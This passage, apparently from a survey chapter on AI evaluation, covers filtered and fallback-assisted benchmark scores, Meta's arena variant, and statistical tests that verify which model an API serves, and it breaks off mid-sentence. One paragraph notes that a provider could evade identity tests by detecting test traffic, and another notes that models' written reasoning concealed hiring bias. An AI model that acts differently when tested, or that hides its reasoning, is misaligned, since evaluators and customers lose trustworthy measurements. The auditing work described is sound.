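Anthropic's system card reports some scores for Mythos 5, some for Fable 5 and some for both, and labels them accordingly. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 with its fallback scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Mythos 5 therefore led Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points, but Fable 5, the product on general sale, led it by only 1.6. For ProgramBench, in which a model reconstructs software from a compiled program, Anthropic gave only a Mythos 5 score because the cybersecurity filters block the task. Its GPQA Diamond score, 94.1%, is also for Mythos 5.

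### Capability and service

These evaluators were measuring different things. Suppose the filters stop a share *r* of the questions, Fable 5 correctly answers a share *a* of the remaining questions, and Opus 4.8 correctly answers a share *b* of the stopped ones. Let *c* be the share of the stopped questions that Fable 5 would have answered correctly if allowed to answer.

| What the score measures | Formula | GPQA Diamond |
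|---|---|---|
| What a customer receives with the fallback on | (1 − r)a + rb | 93.18% |
| What a customer receives with the fallback off | (1 − r)a | 55.56% |
| Accuracy on questions Fable 5 answered itself | a | About 93%, if a and b are equal |
| The model's capability | (1 − r)a + rc | 94.1%, from Anthropic's test of Mythos 5 |

If *a* and *b* are equal, *r* is about 40%. An ordinary customer can measure everything in the first three rows but cannot observe *c*. An outsider could therefore conclude only that Fable 5's capability on this test was between 55.56% and about 96%.

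Both of Vals AI's scores are valid, but they apply to different users. A company that calls the API with the default settings gets refusals on questions like these, so 55.56% reflects its experience. Someone asking the same questions in the Claude app also gets answers from Opus 4.8, so 93.18% is the better guide. A government assessing how dangerous stolen weights would be needs the capability score, and both of Vals AI's figures depend too much on the filters for that purpose.

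The score on questions the filters leave untouched can mislead, because the filters don't remove questions at random. If they remove mostly hard ones, the score makes the model look better than it is. Comparing rival models on the same remaining questions, as Agents' Last Exam seems to have done, is fair, but the result covers only the subjects the filters leave alone.

### Moving filters and later versions

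Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters without changing the model's name. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic warned in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests.

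Mercor, a company that makes benchmarks for professional work, re-ran its tests on Fable 5 and reported the results in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. The model scored 54.8% on Mercor's software benchmark, APEX-SWE, roughly 10 points below its June result. Nearly all of the drop came from tasks on diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On APEX-Agents, which covers other professional work, the score barely changed (43.6% before, 43.3% after).

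Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, and the pattern fits that explanation. However, the 10-point size of the drop is harder to explain by handovers alone. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE, about 20 points below the original Fable 5, so it would have had to take over about half of the tasks, assuming it did as well on those as on the others. If refusals ended the attempt instead, refusals in about one attempt in six would be enough. A log of which model answered each request would settle whether handovers or refusals caused the drop.

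In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, and made Opus 5 the fallback model. Vals AI's 55.56% figure is therefore probably out of date even for Fable 5, although the reduction on GPQA questions may differ from the reduction across Anthropic's products.

Evaluators have since made a routine of what they improvised in June. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), published with that model's release in September, gives several scores both ways:

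| Benchmark | With fallback | Assisted tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

On SRE Bench, a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The overall score of 23% corresponds to 60 solved tasks, 28 of which Fable 5.1 solved without help. Those 28 are 11% of all tasks, but about 42% of the 67 that Fable 5.1 attempted alone. The same run therefore supports three different scores, though the highest may partly reflect easier tasks.

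Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's default fallback and reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 8% for Fable 5, which was a share of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* labels the model "Max, Default Fallback". Artificial Analysis (2026) also used a fallback outside the Fable models, testing Claude Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 as its fallback.

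Evaluators can now tell from the API response whether a request was refused or another model answered it, but they have to check. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refused request returns a successful response with a field marking the refusal. A harness that reads only the text will record the empty reply as a wrong answer. If fallback to another model is on, the response names the model that answered. After one switch, later turns of the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, without the block that normally marks a switch. The evaluator therefore has to check the model field on every turn, and long agent tasks have many turns. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* says that Inspect, the institute's free evaluation tool, now handles the fallback and records which model produced each reply.

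A model can also refuse partway through a task. LatchBio, which makes biology benchmarks, found that on most of its tests, Fable 5.1's refusals usually came after it had begun the analysis. In the median case, it had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. Screening the questions in advance for risky wording would miss many of these refusals.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the arena

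Anthropic told users that another model might answer. In an older case, Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with a score from a model it never offered to users. Its announcement gave a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The votes produce chess-style ratings, and 1417 ranked second. The small print said that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta released the weights of a different version.

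Because the released version's weights were public, anyone could compare it with the arena's version, and users soon noticed that the arena's version wrote longer, chattier answers with many emojis. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. It also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the released version, which ranked 32nd. With a closed model, users would have needed a way to recognise the model from its replies to make the same comparison.

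A few weeks later, Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the problem went beyond one model. Developers could test many private variants on the arena and publish only the best result, and Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. They proposed limiting the number of private variants and banning developers from withdrawing scores.

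Part of the benefit of testing many variants is luck. With 3,000 votes, a rating near the middle of the field has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would score about two standard errors above their average, or roughly 13 points too high. Luck of this size can't explain a fall from second place to 32nd. New votes after the release would gradually remove the error due to luck, but not the gain from choosing a variant that voters actually prefer, and preference for a style may have little to do with accuracy.

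LMArena replied that any developer could submit several variants and that such tests help developers learn what people like. It rejected the proposal to publish scores for unreleased models because the public could not try them. It also disputed some of the paper's numbers, including a claim that arena data could improve performance by up to 112%, which came from an experiment that used an automated judge instead of human voters. The objection to the 112% figure is fair. The argument that any developer could submit several variants is weaker, because the rule still favours companies that can afford to build 27 of them.

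LMArena tightened its rules after the Maverick episode. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. His claim goes further than the 2025 small print, which concerned only the arena.

### Withdrawn, retired and restricted models

Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat any of Fable 5's scores while the model was suspended. On 16 June, during the suspension, Artificial Analysis published a new version of its index that ranked Fable 5 first with 60 points, four ahead of Opus 4.8, and noted that the model was unavailable. The score was still a valid record of an earlier test, but the best model a buyer could use that day was the one ranked second.

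Once a developer retires a model, users can no longer get the version that was scored unless the developer restores it. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and removed it from the API that July, which left customers less than five months to check its scores. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Outsiders could therefore re-run benchmarks on a retired model, but only with Anthropic's cooperation. Without that cooperation, they have to rely on replies that someone saved while the model was still available.

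Access to Mythos 5 was restricted from the start, but outsiders could check some of its scores indirectly by testing Fable 5, which has the same weights according to Anthropic. On SWE-bench Verified, where the filters made little difference, Anthropic reported 95.5% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Fable 5, and Vals AI measured 95.00% for Fable 5. If the models do share weights, that result supports both of Anthropic's figures. The method fails on ProgramBench and much of biology, where the filters keep Fable 5 from answering and the claims about Mythos 5 have the most serious consequences.

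Even official testers may lose access to a restricted model. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* links to a report that Anthropic withheld the next version, Mythos 5.1, from the UK's AI Security Institute before release, and that this was the first time it had left the institute out.

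## Statistical tests of which model an API serves

An API response can include the name of the model that generated it, as Anthropic's responses do after a declared fallback, but the provider supplies that name and customers have no direct way to check it. Asking the model is no better. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that open models could usually name their family and developer, but correctly answered questions about their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time.

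An auditor collects one sample of replies from a reference, meaning a source they trust to run the right model, and another from the endpoint they want to check. They then use a two-sample test to check whether both samples could have come from the same distribution, that is, the same possible replies with the same probabilities.

### Why identical requests get different replies

A simpler check is to send both sources the same prompt and compare the replies word for word. Cai and colleagues tried this with two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, set to always pick the most likely token. Over 100 prompts, replies from commercial APIs never exactly matched those from a local copy.

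One common cause of differing replies is deliberate. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score z_i, and the service picks the next token at random with probability

P(i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

where T is the temperature. If only two tokens are in the running, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and a 99.3% chance at 0.2. At zero, the service should always take the token with the highest score.

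Replies can differ even then because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the last digits of the sum. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab showing that the results depend on how many requests the server processes in the same batch. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores when the server is more or less busy. It may also go to a different type of chip or a different version of the software. These small differences can decide which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher, and the model builds the rest of its reply on that token.

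A mismatch between two replies is therefore weak evidence that they came from different models. The auditor has to show that replies from the two sources differ more than replies from the same source do.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that does this using only text. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts. The main experiments used 25, each asking the model to continue a 100-character extract from Wikipedia in one of five languages.
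2. The auditor sends each prompt ten times to the reference and ten times to the endpoint, at a temperature of 1 and with a limit of 50 tokens per reply. This gives 250 replies from each source.
3. For any two replies to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token. If the API returns only text, the auditor compares characters instead. This measure of similarity is called a string kernel.
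4. The auditor averages the similarity over pairs from the reference (A), pairs from the endpoint (B) and mixed pairs with one reply from each (C). The test statistic is A + B − 2C.
5. The auditor pools all the replies, shuffles them into two new groups and recalculates the statistic, many times over. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the original one.

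Suppose two reference replies agree at 12 of the 50 positions on average, two endpoint replies at 16, and a mixed pair at 10. Without the scaling that Gao and colleagues apply, the statistic is 12 + 16 − 2 × 10 = 8. If both sources ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero. Counting only identical replies would be much less useful, because two 50-token replies at this temperature are rarely identical.

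In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered versions of five open models. Some versions had weights stored at lower precision, and others had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected nearly every swap between 13 different models, including five closed models from OpenAI, but its power fell to about 75% for some pairs of Llama models.

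Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged 11 endpoints: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. The false-alarm rate was 1%, so less than one false flag would be expected among 31 endpoints. Each test cost less than $1. All four of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company.

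The flags don't show that any of these five companies swapped the model, because lower precision, a watermark or a mishandled sampling setting would also change the text. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its replies were also less varied. In the three samples Gao and colleagues print for one prompt, Perplexity's endpoint gave the same publisher and year for a book every time, while the reference gave different details. A lower temperature than they requested could produce that pattern.

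A detectable difference may also have little effect on a benchmark score. Cai and colleagues measured 78.2% on MMLU for Llama-3-70B and 77.8% for a version with 8-bit weights. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared seven hosted DeepSeek routes and found little detectable relationship between a route's distance from the reference and its accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Occasional large deviations did coincide with lower pass rates on Terminal-Bench, perhaps because one bad step can ruin a long task. Seven routes are too few to rule out a modest effect on GPQA Diamond, but an endpoint that fails an identity test could still reproduce a published score on a short test.

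### Watching an endpoint over time

An auditor can also use an endpoint's past replies as the reference. Early attempts relied on benchmarks. The best-known is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, which compared versions of ChatGPT on several tasks. It took thousands of queries. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the versions were publicly identified as different, so the study didn't test for unannounced changes.

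Scores of this kind can also fall when a model's behaviour changes but its ability doesn't. If a new version puts formatting marks around its code, a grader that runs the whole reply as a program may mark correct answers wrong. The change still matters, because it may also break the customer's software.

Regular benchmarking is also expensive. DailyBench spent $5 a day testing five models four times a day, and stopped after 40 days.

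Log probability tracking needs only one token in and one token out. The auditor sends the letter "x", asks for a single token and records the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates, usually between 5 and 20 of them. After repeating this on two occasions, the auditor averages each token's log probability on each occasion and calculates

S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|

where a_i and b_i are the two averages for token *i*, and n is the number of different tokens. If three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first period and −0.6, −1.0 and −3.3 in the second, S is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2. The auditor gets a p-value by shuffling the two sets of replies, as in Model Equality Testing.

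A prompt of one unrelated letter can be enough to detect a change, because fine-tuning or quantisation usually changes weights throughout the model, which shifts its probabilities on almost any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tested this method, log probability tracking, on 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas Model Equality Testing did so only when half of the weights were removed. Across all the alterations, log probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a 100-question algebra test from MMLU and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. The confidence intervals for the first two overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probability tracking over the algebra test is its lower price.

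At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly tracking costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing and $332 for the algebra test. These figures seem to cover one reply per prompt each hour, but each comparison in the experiments used ten from each side. A customer spending $0.14 a year would therefore need to collect replies for several hours to confirm a change.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's, using a strict threshold to avoid false alarms. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, so public weights don't guarantee that a hosting company's customers get a fixed model.

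No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. At least one suspected change was probably superficial, because the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Two others appeared on both the free and paid versions of an endpoint, so the number of separate events is slightly lower than 37.

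OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of tracking, though about six would be expected at the average rate. OpenAI may have kept its models unusually stable, but the test may also have missed some changes, because a change had to be larger to count on an endpoint whose output normally varied more.

The method works only where the API returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, 23% of reachable endpoints returned them. When Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025, Anthropic was among the companies that didn't offer them. Later that year, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone identified the bugs. At the worst point, they affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason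 to monitor endpoints using text alone.

One method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply. At a temperature of zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a small change to the model. On a tied prompt, rounding makes the first token vary between the two, and a small change to the weights usually breaks the tie. The auditor finds such prompts by sending many short ones three times each and keeping those that produce more than one first token.

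Later checks use three replies to each of five tied prompts. If both tokens are equally likely, all three replies to one prompt will match a quarter of the time, and this will happen on all five prompts in about 1 in 1,000 checks. Hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year, while the closest competing text-only method cost $67 and was slightly less accurate.

In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, where the company reported redirecting requests for an older Mistral model to a different, newer one. None of the 37 earlier detections was confirmed this well. But a wider search for tied prompts covered only cheap endpoints, and it failed on two that hid the model's reasoning, because the auditor couldn't see the first token. The method may therefore be harder to use on the expensive reasoning models whose scores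 attract the most attention.

### Unofficial resellers

Some customers can't buy from the developer because of where they live or how they pay, so they use unofficial resellers, which *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls shadow APIs. The researchers found 92 projects that used a language model's API in the public code behind papers from two 2024 conferences, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. They then searched other code for those shadow APIs' addresses and identified 17 services used in 187 papers, most of them accepted by peer-reviewed venues.

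Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints across three of the services, with eight models at each. The most striking result was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, through Google's API but about 37% through each of the three resellers.

All three endpoints passed the identity check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so that fall is not good evidence of a swapped model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have served the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. The three scores were nearly identical, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier or a setting that none of the resellers passed on correctly. Whatever the cause, a researcher who reported 37% as Gemini 2.5 Flash's score would have seriously misrepresented Google's product.

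The identity check used LLMmap, a program that compares replies to a fixed set of questions with those of known models and reports the closest match. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. One reseller's GPT-4o mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Two requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model seemed to reach its ordinary chat model.

Not all 11 failures look like fraud. In four, the closest match was newer or larger than the model on sale, and a dishonest reseller would have little reason to supply GPT-5 to someone who had ordered GPT-5 mini. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, another small open model, but scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A model that small could hardly have scored so well, so either the services handled the mathematics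 problems differently or the match was wrong.

In a controlled test with known models, LLMmap was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. At that false-positive rate, it would wrongly flag only about one of the 24 endpoints if all were honest. But the controlled test covered only three kinds of swap, and error rates may be higher with real resellers. The audit shows that many of these endpoints were unreliable, but 45.83% is a poor estimate of how many resellers cheat.

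The suspected Qwen swap also shows that re-running a benchmark can fail to reveal a different model. Zhang and colleagues measured 42.9% on GPQA Diamond for Qwen2.5-7B and 44.6% for the official GPT-4o mini, a gap far too small to detect with 198 questions. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, where the scores were 3.3% and 14.4%.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that papers report the full endpoint address and access date, and that researchers keep the raw replies. Four of the 17 services have already closed, so saved replies may be the only evidence left of which models they served.

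### Newer and cheaper identity tests

Model Equality Testing sends the same prompts repeatedly, which costs money and looks unlike ordinary use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one API reply per prompt, because it compares that reply with many generated by a local copy of the model. The test scores each reply by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens the reply's tokens appear, then ranks the API reply's score among the local ones.

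If both sources run the same model, the API's reply is equally likely to take any position in that ranking. Over many prompts, the positions should be evenly spread, and clustering suggests a different model. Zhu and colleagues report that this test has higher power than Model Equality Testing for the same number of API calls. It requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

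*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. The auditor asks the reference model to suggest obscure facts with numerical answers, repeats each question with different instructions and settings, and keeps only the questions that always get the same answer. The answer can be wrong. A consistent mistake, such as the same wrong founding year for a small newspaper, may even be more useful, because a different model would be unlikely to make it.

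The auditor then runs the whole set on the reference model again to measure how often its answers change. For Claude Opus 4.6, 4.3% of answers changed across its 681 questions. An endpoint sold as Opus 4.6 would fail if roughly 8% of its answers differed from the reference's, a threshold that allows for chance variation in both that estimate and the later test.

The test detected all 155 swaps to a model of the same or a lower price tier, with no false alarms in 16 checks of endpoints that served the claimed model. Fang and colleagues also ran 30 trials in which they changed the instructions, temperature or background documents but kept the model. Their test raised no alarms in these trials, while Model Equality Testing raised an alarm in 29. Those alarms are errors if the aim is to identify a change of model, but Gao and colleagues designed their test to detect any change in the text. A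 customer whose application depends on exact behaviour may want to know about a new hidden instruction as well as a new model.

Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints at six resellers and flagged seven, six of which were sold as Claude models. Two of the seven were near the threshold, with mismatch rates of 8.2% and 9.0%. On seven platforms that sold Opus 4.6 at two prices, the cheaper version failed on five and the more expensive one on one. But Zhang and colleagues had found no relationship between price and accuracy among their 24 endpoints, so a higher price is at best a weak sign of quality.

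The most expensive audit by Fang and colleagues, of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67. That excludes creating the questions, which cost $7.07 for a set of six earlier models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, reduced the cost further by asking models to choose a letter, number or colour from a short list. Models favour different options even when asked to choose at random. The auditor asks each of five such questions 50 times and uses a chi-squared test to compare the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from the reference.

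An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models in the cost analysis, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The stored answers cost between $0.06 and $0.96. For these four models, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time under fixed settings. It was much less reliable when the settings changed. GPT-6 Sol failed the test every time under the largest changes, such as a new persona, even though the model was the same.

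| Test | Source | Reference | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Gao and colleagues | Weights or another endpoint | Under $1 per test |
| Log probability tracking | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | Log probabilities from the same endpoint at an earlier date | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| Tied prompts | Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | Earlier replies from the same endpoint | About $2.20 a year, hourly |
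| Rank-based test | Zhu and colleagues | A local copy of the weights | One API reply per prompt, plus local computing |
| Edge-of-knowledge facts | Fang and colleagues | A trusted endpoint | Up to $0.67 per audit, plus creating the questions |
| Simple choices | Miao and colleagues | A trusted endpoint | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit, plus stored answers |

### The missing reference

All these tests depend on the reference. For a Llama model, the auditor can use Meta's published weights. For a closed model, outsiders have only the developer's own endpoint, an authorised host's endpoint or replies saved earlier. Wu and colleagues state that their method assumes the reference endpoint is authentic. Fang and colleagues needed a similar assumption because their reference for Claude Opus 4.6 was Amazon's service, which they reached through OpenRouter.

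The tests can therefore show that two endpoints behave alike, or that one endpoint has stayed the same, but not that either serves the model in the developer's published table. If, from the day of release, a developer had sold a weaker model than the one it scored, an honest reseller would still match the official endpoint, and later checks would find no change. Such a gap can arise without deception, as with OpenAI's o3. An auditor who began tracking o3 at its release in April 2025 would have had no sample from the system that scored 25% on FrontierMath the previous December.

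An endpoint can also pass an identity test and still send some benchmark questions to another model. Claude Fable 5's filters stopped roughly 40% of GPQA Diamond questions in Vals AI's run, but they would be very unlikely to stop a request to choose a colour. An auditor can reduce this problem by running Model Equality Testing on the benchmark questions, although the longer replies would make the test more expensive.

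A provider could defeat a test by recognising the test's requests and treating them differently from ordinary traffic. New questions that resemble normal use make this harder but can't rule it out, so Cai and colleagues favour hardware that can attest to the model it is running.

The tests are more useful for third-party scores. An evaluator who runs GPQA Diamond through an endpoint can collect a reference sample on the same day and publish it with the score. With the method of Miao and colleagues, the sample would cost $0.96 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and each later check would cost about $0.05. A customer who uses the same settings could then check whether the endpoint still behaves like the one the evaluator tested. A developer could also publish a sample from the model behind its own scores, but outsiders would have to trust that it came from that model.

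## Fairness audits through an API

Someone who knows which model an endpoint serves can also test how that model treats different groups of people. There are two main ways to do this with queries alone.

With *paired inputs*, the auditor sends the same text twice and changes only a marker of group membership, such as a name. Economists have tested human employers this way. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Those with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Running the same experiment on a model through an API is much cheaper.

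With a *labelled set*, the auditor collects cases for which the group and the correct answer are known, sends each one to the model and compares error rates across groups. For some questions, such as who should have been hired, there may be no agreed answer.

### Two measures of a fairness gap

*Demographic parity* means that each group gets the favourable answer equally often. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, measure departures from it as

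P(yes | group 1) − P(yes | group 0)

If a model approves loans for 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points. US employment regulators use a ratio instead. Under their "four-fifths rule", each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. This model would pass, because 50/60 is 83%. A model that approves 10% of men and 7% of women has a gap of 3 points, but it would fail, because 7/10 is 70%. An auditor who chose the measure after seeing the results could make either model look fair.

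The *gap in error rates* is

P(wrong | group 1) − P(wrong | group 0)

The two measures can conflict. Suppose 60% of the men and 50% of the women who apply for a loan would repay it. A perfect model would have no gap in error rates but a 10-point gap in approvals. Approving 55% of each group would close that gap, but the bank would have to refuse some men who would repay and approve some women who wouldn't. Even if the error rate were 5% for both groups, the errors would hurt men and favour women, so auditors often count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately.

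Paired inputs test only whether the marker itself, such as a name, changes the answer. A model that ignores names can still approve fewer women if it penalises part-time work, and a paired test would miss that. A gap in a paired test is good evidence that the marker affects the answer, but a name can also suggest age or social class, so a careful auditor uses many names for each group.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

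The best-known early API audits tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first examined two standard collections of test photographs and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other were lighter-skinned. On the second, a classifier that got 30% of darker-skinned faces wrong and no lighter-skinned ones would have an overall error rate of only about 4%.

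They then built a more balanced set of 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by skin type and gender, and sent them to services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The services' overall error rates ranged from about 6% to 12%. The highest error rate from any service was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

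In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same group, follow-up | Overall error, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
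| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still had error rates like those of the three companies before the publicity. This comparison is the main evidence that naming companies made them improve, but it is only suggestive, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier and two companies make a small control group. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs to prepare for, so their services may have improved less in ordinary use than in the audit.

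An average can also hide large differences between groups. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people in the photographs but accounted for more than three quarters of Amazon's errors.

IBM tested its new version on a similar set of photographs that it had compiled and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. Different photographs or confidence settings could explain some of the gap, but this is an early example of a company reporting a much better fairness score than outsiders measured.

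Amazon disputed the audit's results, saying that the researchers had tested an outdated version and that guessing someone's gender is different from recognising their face. The first objection only limits the findings to the service as it was in August 2018. The second is correct, so the audit provides little evidence about false matches in police searches.

### Hiring and lending audits of language models

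In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Women got higher scores than men with similar qualifications, while Black men got lower ones. If an employer hired everyone above a certain score, the differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

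In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) asked models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to interview a candidate. Earlier work had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove bias. But when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, despite such instructions. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

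Donald Bowen, McKay Price and colleagues (2024) found a bias in the other direction in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. They took real mortgage applications and changed the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. In this case, telling the model to make unbiased decisions did remove the gap in approvals.

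These results don't support a general statement that language models favour or disadvantage Black people. The task, the prompt and the model all differed, and any of them might change the direction of the gap. An employer checking whether its screening tool is fair should test the exact prompt the tool uses. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the numbers may not apply to the ones they sell now.

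### BBQ scores

Developers publish little about bias. When they do publish a number, it is often a score on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Alicia Parrish, Angelica Chen and colleagues released in 2021. BBQ has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about stereotypes in nine categories, such as age, race and religion.

One question describes a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a ride on a phone, and asks which of them was uncomfortable using it. The model can choose the grandfather, the grandson or "can't be determined". The third answer is correct in the ambiguous version, which doesn't include enough information to tell. The other version adds a sentence that shows who was uncomfortable, and the correct answer sometimes contradicts the stereotype.

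The benchmark measures bias among the answers that name a person:

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name a person) − 1

The result is 0 if stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers are equally common, and 1 if all of them are stereotyped. For ambiguous questions, evaluators multiply this result by the share of questions the model got wrong.

That last step can make a strong tendency look tiny. Suppose a model correctly says "can't be determined" on 980 of 1,000 ambiguous questions, and 15 of its other 20 answers follow the stereotype. Then *s* is 0.5, and the reported bias is 0.5 × 0.02, or 1%. That scaling is reasonable for a model that can decline to guess. But a model that screens job applicants has to decide on every one, and the tendency that affected 2% of the BBQ answers could affect all of its decisions.

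A single BBQ score can also hide what kind of mistakes a model makes. In its system card for o1-preview (2024), OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered 97% of the ambiguous questions and 72% of the clear ones correctly, while o1-preview answered 63% and 94% correctly. GPT-4o was too reluctant to answer and o1-preview was too willing to guess, but this difference is lost when each model's two scores are averaged to 84.5% and 78.5%.

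A good BBQ score and a poor hiring audit can both be correct for other reasons. Biases in opposite directions can cancel out across the nine categories. The questions have been public for years, so contamination is possible. BBQ tests for stereotypes, and a model that has learned to avoid them could still favour one group when it ranks candidates, as in Karvonen and Marks's results.

### How many queries an audit needs

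To estimate a gap between two groups to within *w* at 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

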